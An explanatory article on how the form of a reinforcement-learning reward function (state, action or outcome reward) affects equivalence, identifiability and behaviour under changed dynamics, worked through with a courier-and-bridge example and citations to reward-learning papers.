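# How the form of a reward function changes what a reinforcement-learning agent optimises

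## Rewards, policies and what it means for two rewards to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and a *reward function* is the rule that produces it. In the standard formulation, this rule is the only statement of the goal used in training, whether a designer writes it by hand or an algorithm learns it from data.

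A reward function can score a situation, the action taken in it, or the action's outcome. Textbooks switch freely between these forms because, under certain assumptions, one can rewrite each into the others without changing the best behaviour. Whether the rewritten reward counts as equivalent to the original depends on which properties must stay the same.

### The model of a task

A reinforcement-learning task is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the *dynamics* P(s' | s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,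 2024) sets out this model for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and most of the definitions below follow that paper.

One small example recurs from here on. A courier robot stands on one side of a river and makes one choice. The bridge gets it across with probability 0.98, for a reward of 10; otherwise it falls in the river, for a reward of −90. The road is slower but always arrives, for a reward of 6. The MDP has three states (start, far bank and river) and two actions, and the run ends with the crossing. On average the bridge is worth

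0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 9.8 − 1.8 = 8,

which beats the road's 6, so the bridge is the best choice.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities of acting. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between bridge and road". The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along one run:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

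With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later counts as 8.1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Because most tasks involve chance, the measure of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over all the runs that the policy and the dynamics can produce.

Three further quantities break this average down by state and action, each for a given policy:

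- The *value function* V(s) = E[G | start in s] is the expected return from state s onwards.
- The *Q-function* Q(s,a) = Σ P(s' | s,a) · [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], summed over next states s', is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.
- The *advantage* A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

If the courier tosses a coin to choose between the bridge and the road, Q is 8 for the bridge and 6 for the road. V at the start is 7, so the advantage is +1 for the bridge and −1 for the road.

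An *optimal policy* takes only actions with the highest Q⋆(s,a), where Q⋆ is the Q-function that assumes the best possible choices from then on. The corresponding value function is V⋆(s) = max_a Q⋆(s,a). Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy. Skalse and Abate point out that every optimal policy maximises J, but a policy that maximises J may not be optimal, because it can still choose badly in states it has no chance of visiting.

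### Three forms of reward

A *state reward* R(s) assigns a number to being in a state, an *action reward* R(s,a) to taking an action in a state, and an *outcome reward* R(s,a,s') to a particular transition. *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019) draws this distinction. None of these rewards can depend on anything earlier in the run. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies rewards under this restriction.

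The courier's reward as given above is an outcome reward, because it has to distinguish a successful crossing of the bridge from a fall. An action reward has one number for "bridge" and one for "road", so the best it can do is assign 8 to setting out on the bridge, a figure that the courier never received in any run of the original task. A state reward is more limited still. Both routes lead to the same far bank, so R(s) must give them the same number there, x, and the river another number, y. The road then earns x and the bridge 0.98x + 0.02y (discounting multiplies both alike). The bridge is better only if y is larger than x, which means the designer rewards the courier more for falling in than for arriving. Adding states that record which route the courier took solves this problem.

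Authors pick whichever form suits their work. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward function directly as R(s,a), the mean of the rewards the dynamics may return. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) starts from an outcome reward and replaces it with its average to simplify a proof about expected returns. In aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, from the online companion to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, students convert R(s,a,s') into R(s,a), and then R(s,a) into R(s), while keeping the optimal policies.

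The choice still matters for theory. Skalse and Abate work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They note that Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which founded the field, used rewards that depend only on the state, and that Cao and colleagues in 2021 used rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, many more rewards fit the same behaviour, because one outcome's reward can be raised and another's lowered without changing their average. The narrower forms don't allow this change, which is known in the literature as S'-redistribution and is called *outcome redistribution* here.

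### Four senses of "equivalent"

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define equivalence relative to something computed from a reward function, such as its set of optimal policies. Two rewards are equivalent for that purpose when the computation gives the same result for both. If one such result determines another, any change of reward that preserves the first also preserves the second.

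Four such results matter for what follows: the optimal policies, the ordering of all policies, the expected return of each policy up to a shared constant, and the full distribution of returns. Agreement on any of them implies agreement on those before it. With only the bridge and the road to choose from, two rewards that agree on the best policy also agree on the ordering, so suppose that the courier may also stay where it is, for a reward of 0. The table compares the original reward with five altered ones.

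| Change to the courier's reward | Average for bridge, road, staying | Same optimal policies | Same policy ordering | Same expected return up to a constant | Same distribution of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 for the road instead of 6 | 8, 5, 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| Double every reward | 16, 12, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Add 5 to every reward | 13, 11, 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
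| Pay 8 for the bridge, fall or no fall | 8, 6, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Charge 1,000 for falling in from the road | 8, 6, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Agreement on the optimal policies is a loose requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that R₁ and R₂ meet it exactly when there is some function ψ of the state for which

Σ P(s' | s,a) · [R₂(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ serves as a new set of state values. The right actions have to attain it and the wrong ones have to fall short, by any amount at all. The road could pay 5 or −5,000 and the bridge would remain the best choice.

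The *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies by J(π). Cutting the road's reward from 6 to 5 leaves the bridge first, the road second and staying last, but it changes the policy ordering because policies may also randomise. A courier that takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays earns 5.6 on average, which is worse than the road at 6 but better than the road at 5. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, in one-step tasks, two rewards order all policies alike exactly when the expected reward under one is a positive multiple of that under the other, plus a constant. The proof uses the fact that, under either reward, the expected reward of a mixture of two policies is the same mixture of their expected rewards. The function that converts expected reward under one into expected reward under the other must therefore preserve mixtures, and a strictly increasing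 function that does so is a straight line.

For tasks with many steps, Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same ordering of policies if and only if the first can be turned into the second by positive scaling, outcome redistribution and *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged, and shaping shifts them all by the same constant. So if two rewards give the same ordering, their expected returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

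The scale of the rewards can matter a good deal. Skalse and colleagues also consider the Boltzmann-rational policy, a common model of imperfect choice, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β · A⋆(s,a)), where A⋆ is the advantage under optimal play and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. With β = 1, the courier takes the bridge about 88% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to about 98%, because the policy depends on the size of the gaps between actions as well as their order. Adding 5 to all the rewards leaves it at 88%.

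Agreement up to a constant is also the natural standard for a bonus, meaning a second reward F added to the original R, if the bonus must be safe whatever R is. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that F preserves the optimal policies for every R exactly when it preserves the policy ordering for every R, and that both hold exactly when every policy has the same expected return C under F. Adding F then changes every policy's expected return by C. The weak and stronger senses of equivalence therefore coincide for a bonus that must work with any reward, but they can differ for a change to one particular reward. Some definitions require the constant to be zero. *RUDDER* (2018), which deals with rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them, calls two tasks "return-equivalent" if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both.

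None of this constrains how the returns spread around their average. Under the original reward, the bridge gives 10 in 98 runs out of 100 and −90 in the other two. Under the averaged reward, it gives 8 every time. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, show the same thing in a stock-keeping problem with two periods and random demand. Ordering two units for an empty warehouse gives a reward of −8, 0 or 8, depending on sales, and the averaged reward replaces all three with 0. Both versions have the same best policy for expected total reward and the same expected total under it, but the distributions of the total differ. Anyone who cares about the chance of a bad result therefore needs the strongest of the four senses of equivalence. Very few changes to the reward satisfy it, but the charge of 1,000 in the last row of the table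 does, because the road never leads into the river and the courier never incurs the charge.

All four senses of equivalence are defined for a fixed discount factor and fixed dynamics. Skalse and Abate stress that an outcome reward and its average are equivalent only relative to the transition probabilities used for the averaging. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses a stricter relation, which requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all starting states. Positive scaling and potential shaping satisfy this requirement, but averaging does not, because the averages change with the dynamics. A claim that two rewards are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense and the dynamics, and many results in later sections hold in one sense but fail in another.

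### What this means for specifying a goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics. An active and a passive sentence can report the same event in different words. Abel and Ho argue that the numbers in a reward function are likewise only its syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing alone. A reward function gets its meaning from the preference over policies that it produces once we have chosen how to combine rewards over time and chance, so two functions mean the same when they produce the same preference. This reading is sensible for an agent that simply maximises expected return, but it counts too many reward functions as equivalent for the Boltzmann-rational courier, whose behaviour changed when the rewards doubled even though the ordering of policies did not.

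The distinction matters because designers choose the numbers, while training pushes the agent towards the policy that scores highest under them. The reward in use is then a *proxy reward*, which may differ from the *true reward*, the one that would express what the designer wants. If the penalty for the river is L instead of 90, the bridge is worth 9.8 − 0.02L, which exceeds the road's 6 whenever L is below 190. A designer who typed 90 but meant 180 would still get the intended best policy, despite the large error. Typing 180 instead of 200 is a much smaller error, but it would make the courier take the bridge when the designer wanted the road.

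The size of an error in R is thus a poor guide to its effect, and checking only the best policy can miss errors that matter to a learner that doesn't reach the optimum. A large negative reward also doesn't prohibit an outcome, because training weighs it against other rewards. If a fall lowers the return by 90, a one-in-fifty chance of falling on each crossing is still worth taking.

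## Rewriting a reward that depends on the outcome of an action

The courier earns 10 for crossing the bridge safely and −90 for falling in, so its reward depends on how the action turns out. Many algorithms and proofs need a simpler form, R(s,a) or R(s), and there are two standard ways to get one. *Averaging* replaces the possible rewards of an action with their mean. *State augmentation* adds states that record what happened, so a crossing and a fall lead to different states, which can have different rewards. Averaging changes only the reward function, while augmentation also changes the states, dynamics and discount factor but keeps the reward of each outcome separate.

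### The Bellman equation for each form

The tool for checking either method is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. *Making Complex Decisions*, the chapter on MDPs in Russell and Norvig's textbook, gives the equation for a state reward:

V⋆(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ P(s' | s,a) V⋆(s'),

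where the sum runs over next states s'. The exercise from aimacode begins by asking students for the other two versions. For an action reward the equation is

V⋆(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s' | s,a) V⋆(s')],

and for an outcome reward it is

V⋆(s) = max_a Σ P(s' | s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV⋆(s')].

The equations differ only in where the reward appears. R(s) is outside the maximum because it doesn't depend on the action. R(s,a) does, so it must be inside the maximum, but it can stay outside the sum. R(s,a,s') must be inside both because it also depends on the next state. The courier earns nothing after the crossing, so the last equation gives its starting state a value of 8, the larger of the average rewards for the bridge (8) and the road (6).

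The forms also differ in timing. A state reward for the far bank arrives one step after the courier sets out, so it is multiplied by γ, whereas an outcome reward for getting there counts in full. Converting one form to the other has to correct for this delay to keep the returns the same.

The textbook chapter works mostly with state rewards. Its main example is a robot on a four-by-three grid with one blocked square. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Two exit squares give rewards of +1 and −1, and every other square gives −0.04. A state reward is enough here because only the robot's current square matters, not how it got there. A footnote adds that an outcome reward makes some tasks easier to describe but "does not change the problem in any fundamental way", and cites the exercise for the reason.

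### Averaging over the outcomes

The averaged reward is

R̄(s,a) = Σ P(s' | s,a) R(s,a,s').

Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this formula to a version of their stock-keeping problem with no final period. The warehouse holds at most two units. If it has one unit and orders another, it pays 6 for the order and 1 for storage, and earns 8 for each unit sold. Demand is zero, one or two units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the reward is −7, 1 or 9. The averaged reward is 0.25 × (−7) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 1.

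Replacing R with R̄ leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, including the bad ones. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, give a short proof:

1. Fix a policy and a time t. If the agent is in state s at that time and takes action a, the dynamics alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The expected reward for that step, given s and a, is therefore R̄(s,a) by definition.
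2. Average over all the states and actions that can occur at time t under this policy. The expected reward at time t is then E[R̄(s_t,a_t)], whichever of the two rewards the task pays.
3. Multiply by γᵗ and add up over all t. The two sums agree because they agree term by term.
4. Check that the expectation of the infinite sum equals the sum of the expectations. This holds if no reward is larger in size than some bound R_max, because the discounted total then cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ).

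The second step requires each state and action to occur equally often under both rewards. They do, because the reward affects neither the actions a fixed policy chooses nor the states that follow. Detering and colleagues allow the policy to depend on the whole history of states and actions, since the next state still depends only on the latest pair. The argument would fail for a rule that responds to past rewards, such as "avoid the bridge after any reward below −50", because the averaged task never gives such a reward. Learning algorithms also respond to past rewards, so the proof covers the policies an algorithm might end up with, but the algorithm may learn them differently under the two rewards.

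The Bellman equation gives the same result with more detail. For any policy,

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s' | s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] = R̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s' | s,a) V(s').

The equations for Q depend on the outcome reward only through its average, so they are the same for both rewards. In a discounted task they have only one solution, so every policy keeps its Q-function, value function and advantages. The exercise requires only a weaker result, that the optimal policies correspond.

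The 2026 proof was written for *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction as

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[∇log π_θ(a | s) · Q(s,a)],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the policy visits, with less weight on later visits. The reward appears only inside Q, so averaging leaves the gradient unchanged. Detering and colleagues study a regulator that injects capital into banks, where the next state depends on a random price shock and on which banks default. Their algorithm observes rewards of the form r(s,a,s'), while their convergence proof can treat them as if they were r̄(s,a). The bounds in the proof carry over too, because an average of rewards no larger than R_max is itself no larger than R_max.

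The theorem applies to the exact gradient, which is the same for both versions of the task. In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of runs, and these estimates are much noisier when the reward depends on the outcome. The courier's reward for the bridge has a standard deviation of 14, but the averages for bridge and road differ by only 2. It takes 196 crossings to bring the standard error of the bridge's average down to 1. With the averaged reward, one crossing gives the exact average, 8.

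To gain this advantage, someone must know the dynamics before writing the reward. The original rewards, 10 and −90, represent how good or bad each outcome is. The 8 also depends on how often the bridge fails, so it is correct only while the bridge fails once in fifty crossings. No one can recover the original rewards from the 8 alone, because rewards of 9 for a crossing and −41 for a fall have the same average.

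An algorithm can also average over the outcomes from experience. Ma and Yu point out that any method based on a Q-function or value function implicitly makes this simplification, even if the designer hasn't rewritten the reward. Such a method needs no table of probabilities, but it needs enough trials to include the rare outcomes. The courier has a 36% chance of never falling in 50 crossings, in which case its estimate for the bridge is 10.

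### Adding a state for each outcome

State augmentation leaves the original numbers recognisable and changes the task around them. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works through the textbook construction. It places an intermediate state m(s,a,s') between s and s' for each possible transition, as follows:

- Taking action a in state s now leads to m(s,a,s') with the probability P(s' | s,a) with which it used to lead to s'. This step pays nothing.
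- In m(s,a,s') there is only one action, "continue", which always leads to s'. It pays R(s,a,s')/√γ.
- The new discount factor is √γ.

Each step of the original task is now two steps, each with a discount of √γ, so the two together still give a discount of γ. The reward also arrives one of these new steps later than it used to, which multiplies it by an extra √γ. Dividing the reward by √γ cancels this.

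To verify the construction, write the Bellman equation for the new states and substitute. The value of an intermediate state is

V⋆(m(s,a,s')) = R(s,a,s')/√γ + √γV⋆(s'),

and the value of an original state is

V⋆(s) = max_a √γ Σ P(s' | s,a) V⋆(m(s,a,s')).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

V⋆(s) = max_a Σ P(s' | s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV⋆(s')],

which is the equation for the original task. Busa runs the calculation in the other direction, expanding the equation through the intermediate state and reading off which discount and which reward make it match. Since the agent has no real choice in the intermediate states, each policy in the old task corresponds to exactly one in the new. Replacing the maximum with the average over a policy's actions shows that this policy keeps its value too.

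Take the courier with γ = 0.81, so that √γ = 0.9. The task gains three states: "crossed by the bridge", "fell from the bridge" and "crossed by the road". Continuing from them pays 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1, −90/0.9 = −100 and 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7. Seen from the start, the bridge is worth

0.9 × (0.98 × 11.11 + 0.02 × (−100)) = 0.9 × 8.89 = 8,

and the road is worth 0.9 × 6.67 = 6, as before.

The return of each individual run is also unchanged. The reward for step t of the original task, counting from t = 0, now arrives after 2t + 1 short steps, so it contributes (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ · R/√γ = γᵗR to the return. A courier that falls still gets a return of 0.9 × (−100) = −90, and it still falls in one run out of fifty. The whole distribution of returns is therefore the same, so the two tasks are equivalent in the strictest of the four senses.

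Of the two corrections, changing the discount factor matters more. If the designer forgets to divide by √γ, every return shrinks by the same factor, so the bridge is worth 7.2 and the road 5.4, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the designer forgets to change the discount factor, γ = 0.81 applies to each short step. Rewards are then multiplied by about 0.66 over a full step, so the agent discounts later rewards more heavily than the designer intended. Given a choice between 6 now and 8 one full step later, the agent should wait, because 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. With the wrong discount, the later reward is worth only about 5.2 by comparison, so the agent takes the 6.

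### From an action reward to a state reward

The last part of the exercise converts R(s,a) into R(s). Averaging doesn't help here because the policy determines how often the agent takes each action, whereas the dynamics fix the probabilities of the outcomes. If the courier chooses between the bridge and the road by tossing a coin, its average reward over actions is 7. Assigning a reward of 7 to the starting state would give that policy the right expected return, but it would give the same return to "always take the bridge" and "always take the road", so the courier would have no reason to prefer either.

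A state has to record the action instead. For each state and action, add a state m(s,a) that the agent enters with certainty on taking a in s. From there the single action "continue" leads to s' with probability P(s' | s,a). Original states pay nothing, m(s,a) pays R(s,a)/√γ, and the discount factor is again √γ. Substituting as before gives

V⋆(s) = √γ max_a [R(s,a)/√γ + √γ Σ P(s' | s,a) V⋆(s')] = max_a [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s' | s,a) V⋆(s')].

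In the earlier construction, the courier enters m(s,a) before it is settled whether the bridge holds, so the reward there can't depend on the outcome. In this one, the courier enters m(s,a,s') after the outcome is settled. Starting from the averaged rewards of 8 and 6, the earlier construction would give a reward of about 8.9 in the state "on the bridge" and about 6.7 in "on the road".

The exercise presents the conversions as a sequence, from R(s,a,s') to R(s,a) and then to R(s). Carrying out both augmentations would double the number of steps twice and require a discount factor of γ^(1/4), about 0.95 for the courier. The second augmentation is unnecessary because the first already produces a state reward. Each m(s,a,s') has only one action, so its reward depends on the state alone, and every original state has a reward of zero.

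Another version avoids the extra steps. One answer option in MIT's course assignment *HW 6* (2026) uses states of the form (s,a,s'), which means the agent is in s' after just taking action a in s. The agent makes a real choice in every state, and the reward for a transition arrives on the following step. Ma and Yu prove that a construction of this type preserves the distribution of returns. They add a blank starting state with no reward for each original state, and divide every reward by γ to offset the delay. For the courier, −90 becomes about −111 and 10 becomes about 12.3. Their proof also covers tasks in which the same transition can give different rewards at random. For these tasks, the state also records the reward.

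This version gives the agent more information when it chooses. A warehouse manager with one unit left could order differently depending on whether the last period began with one unit or two, which a policy in the original task could not do. This can't raise the best expected return, because future demand and rewards depend only on the present stock. When two orders are equally good, however, a solver may still return a policy that treats the two cases differently, so the policy has to be converted back into one for the original task. MIT includes this conversion in its definition of a *reduction* between classes of MDPs, which consists of converting the task, solving the new one, and turning the optimal policy back into one for the original.

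### What each method needs and what it costs

Averaging requires the probability of every outcome, while augmentation requires only a record of what happened, because the reward in m(s,a,s') can be looked up once s' is known. A programmer can therefore place the extra step between the agent and a simulator without knowing how often the bridge fails. The probabilities still affect the value of the bridge, but through the dynamics rather than the reward.

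The drawback of augmentation is that it adds states, which averaging does not. Creating one state for each transition adds at most |S|² × |A| states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the original task. Most tasks need far fewer because each action can lead to only a few states. The table gives the totals for the three tasks described above, with no states added after a run has ended.

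| Task | Original task, or after averaging | One added state per state and action | One added state per possible outcome | One added state for every s, a and s', possible or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 3 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Warehouse | 3 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Textbook grid | 11 | 47 | 107 | 495 |

A task with 1,000 states, ten actions and three possible outcomes per action would need 30,000 extra states. A computer can manage that, but the added size is why authors who care only about expected return prefer to average the reward over outcomes. Solving the larger task also takes longer. *Value iteration*, a standard algorithm, starts with a guess at the values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to improve it. According to a theorem quoted in MIT's assignment, each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times what it was. After augmentation the factor is √γ, so the guaranteed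 reduction per pass for the courier falls from 19% to 10%, and it takes two passes to guarantee the reduction that one pass did before. Each pass also processes twice as many transitions, 192 instead of 96 on the grid.

In return, augmentation keeps the outcomes separate. After averaging, a successful crossing and a fall both give a reward of 8, and no later calculation can separate them. After augmentation, they give rewards of 11.1 and −100 in different states. This distinction matters if the dynamics change or the risk of a bad run is important, but not to an agent that maximises expected return under fixed dynamics. A state that records more history can also support goals that depend on events before the last step.

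### When the choice of form is more than a formality

Skalse and colleagues call the choice between the three forms "usually a formality" when the aim is to model a task. A reward that depends on s, a and s' can be replaced by an equivalent simpler reward if some states are added to the model, and a simpler reward is already a special case of R(s,a,s') that doesn't depend on every argument. Their description is fair when the designer is free to define the states. The courier's designer, for example, can add a "fell from the bridge" state whenever it is useful.

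An analyst who infers a reward from someone else's behaviour doesn't have that freedom. Skalse and colleagues warn that the data may contain no information about the added states. Choosing a simpler form that leaves those states out then assumes that the person's true reward doesn't depend on the next state, or that it depends on neither the action nor the next state.

Suppose an analyst watches experienced couriers, who always take the bridge, and tries to explain their choice with a state reward on the three original states. As the previous section showed, such a reward favours the bridge only if the river has a higher reward than the far bank, so the analyst would have to conclude that the couriers like falling in. The analyst can avoid this absurd conclusion by adding the states "on the bridge" and "on the road", but only if the records include the route each courier took, not just the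 starting point and destination.

The mistake is harder to notice with an action reward. Suppose the analyst knows the couriers' exact Q-function, which gives the bridge a value of 8. If the reward may depend on the outcome, the analyst can conclude only that 0.98x + 0.02y = 8, where x is the reward for crossing and y the reward for falling. The pairs (10, −90), (9, −41) and (8, 8) all fit. If the analyst assumes an action reward, the only answer is 8. Skalse and colleagues confirm that when rewards are restricted to R(s,a) or R(s), outcome redistribution is impossible and the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. But the assumption alone removes the uncertainty, and the analyst has learned nothing more about how the couriers value falling.

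When the data contain less information than the Q-function, the restriction still leaves some ambiguity, because some potential shaping remains possible. For instance, in a discounted task that never ends, setting Φ to the same constant k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to every reward without making the reward depend on the next state. With γ = 0.81 and k = 10, every reward falls by 1.9 and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

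Even complete records of states and actions would not be enough to determine the reward the couriers receive for a fall. The analyst could reconstruct every m(s,a,s') from such records, but a courier in one of these states has only one available action, so watching it continue gives no information about the reward it receives there. Its choice at the start depends on the rewards for both outcomes, but only through their average.

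Other kinds of data can distinguish the rewards of different outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour and tend to prefer those with the higher return G, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(βG). They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, these choices determine R(s,a,s') for every transition that can occur. If p is the probability that a person prefers a single transition to an empty stretch with a return of 0, the reward is (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)). With β = 0.05, a person who shares the courier's original reward would prefer a safe bridge crossing to the empty stretch about 62% of the time, and a fall about 1% of the time. An action reward of 8 predicts 60% for both, so it would fit these comparisons badly.

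## When the averaged reward stops giving the same behaviour

Replacing an outcome reward with its average leaves every policy's expected return unchanged as long as the dynamics stay the same. The dynamics can change, for example when a bridge wears out. Even if they don't, the replacement can change the agent's behaviour when the task calls for avoiding the worst results rather than doing well on average.

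### A worn bridge

Suppose the courier's bridge deteriorates, so that a crossing succeeds with probability 0.90 instead of 0.98. Under the outcome reward, the bridge is now worth

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−90) = 0,

and the road, still worth 6, becomes the best choice. The averaged reward for the bridge stays at 8, which was correct only for the old probabilities. An agent trained on it keeps taking the bridge and, measured by the original reward, loses 6 per crossing compared with the road.

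A smaller change, such as the bridge failing once in 20 crossings rather than once in 50, would have the same effect. If crossings succeed with probability p, the bridge is worth 100p − 90, which drops below 6 once p is less than 0.96.

More training under the averaged reward doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that crosses the worn bridge 1,000 times receives 8 every time, including the hundred or so times it falls in. Under the outcome reward it receives −90 for each fall, and its estimate for the bridge moves towards 0. An algorithm that averages the outcomes it experiences can therefore adjust to a change in the dynamics for as long as it keeps learning. If training stops before the bridge wears out, its stored Q-value of 8 will be as out of date as the designer's figure.

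State augmentation avoids the problem because it assigns the reward for a fall to a separate state. With γ = 0.81, as before, the bridge is now worth 0.9 × (0.90 × 11.11 + 0.10 × (−100)) = 0. So an agent that plans with the new probabilities takes the road.

### Outcome redistribution

Averaging is one of many changes to the reward that are harmless only under fixed dynamics. For given dynamics P, a reward R₂ is an *outcome redistribution* of R₁ if, for every state and action,

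Σ P(s' | s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = Σ P(s' | s,a) R₁(s,a,s').

Skalse and colleagues, who introduced the idea, point out that this also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, since these have zero weight in the sums.

As before, x is the courier's reward for crossing the bridge and y its reward for falling in, with 0.98x + 0.02y = 8. If d = y − x is the gap between the two rewards, then at a success probability of p the bridge is worth

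8 + (0.98 − p) · d.

The table applies this formula to three rewards that all average 8 on the original bridge.

| Reward for crossing | Reward for falling | Worth at p = 1 | At p = 0.98 | At p = 0.90 | At p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −90 | 10 | 8 | 0 | −40 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 106 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 56 |

The last row gives the courier a reward of 106 for falling into the river. On the original bridge, every policy has the same expected return under this reward as under the first row, so no test based on expected returns could distinguish the two rewards. On the worn bridge, the agent prefers the bridge to the road by 10, up from 2 on the original, and its preference grows as the bridge gets more dangerous. If the bridge were perfectly safe, the agent would have no reason to choose it over the road.

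An averaged reward can stop giving the same behaviour even when the dynamics don't become more dangerous. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes it right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. They compare two rewards that both average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for left, and 0 for up or down. When the floor stops being slippery, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

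For example, suppose the first reward is 1 for any step that ends further right, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any step that ends further left. The second is 2 for a diagonal step to the right and −1 for a straight one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to move right averages 1 under the first reward and (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 under the second. Once every move is exact, the diagonal steps no longer occur, so moving right always gives −1 under the second reward.

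### How wrong a redistributed reward can be

Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can produce any expected reward whatsoever under the new dynamics. Take a reward R₁, training dynamics P₁, new dynamics P₂, and a function L that assigns an arbitrary number to each state and action. Then some outcome redistribution R₂ of R₁ under P₁ satisfies

Σ P₂(s' | s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = L(s,a)

for every state and action at which P₁ and P₂ differ. The proof needs only a little linear algebra:

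1. Fix a state and action at which the dynamics differ. Write the probabilities of the next states as vectors p₁ and p₂, the original rewards as a vector r₁, and the unknown new rewards as a vector r.
2. The new rewards have to satisfy two equations. Redistribution requires p₁ · r = p₁ · r₁, and the target requires p₂ · r = L(s,a).
3. Neither probability vector is a multiple of the other. If p₂ were c times p₁, adding up the entries on both sides would give 1 = c, and the two vectors would be equal.
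4. Two linear equations whose coefficient vectors are independent always have a solution, whatever the numbers on the right-hand side.
5. Each state and action has its own entries in the reward function, so one can solve the equations separately for each pair and keep R₁ wherever the dynamics agree.

When the courier's probability of success falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the solution is x = 8 − 0.25(L − 8) for crossing and y = 8 + 12.25(L − 8) for falling in, where L is the average reward on the worn bridge. Setting L = 0 gives the original rewards, and L = 16 gives x = 6 and y = 106. For the worn bridge to average 1,000, the rewards must be −240 for crossing and 12,160 for falling in. These rewards still average 8 on the original bridge.

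The theorem matters for a learner whose data determine the reward only up to redistribution, because such a learner could settle on any of these pairs, even with unlimited data. The previous section showed that the exact Q-function leaves this ambiguity in the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that the same is true of anything computed from the Q-function, including the optimal policies and the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent.

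Skalse and Abate also show that after any change in the dynamics, even for only one state and action, two rewards that fit the same training data can have different optimal policies. By their measure of distance between reward functions, the two can be as far apart under the new dynamics as the measure allows. They prove a matching result for a change in the discount factor, where the ambiguity comes from potential shaping.

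These worst-case results put no limit on the size of the rewards. For the bridge to be worth 0 when its success probability falls only to 0.97, the rewards would have to be 24 for crossing and −776 for falling. If the two rewards are known to differ by at most 100, the bridge is worth between 7 and 9 at 0.97, so it still beats the road. At 0.90, the same limit gives a range from 0 to 16, which is too wide to settle the choice. A small change in dynamics is therefore much less worrying when there is good reason to believe that the rewards are moderate. Skalse and Abate outline a probabilistic version of their analysis in which the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple or sparse functions. The reason for choosing that set has to come from outside the data.

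### Why the result needs rewards that depend on the next state

An action reward assigns a single number to the bridge, so there is nothing to redistribute. In the proof, all the entries of r would have to be equal, so p₁ · r and p₂ · r would also be equal, and the two equations could not have different targets. Skalse and colleagues therefore note that their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

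This is a good reason to learn only action rewards if the true reward ignores the outcome. A bridge toll, for example, is the same whether or not the courier falls in, and it stays the same when the bridge wears out. But the courier's true reward depends on the outcome, so a learner restricted to action rewards would settle on 8 and take the wrong route when the bridge is worn.

### Rewards learned in simulation

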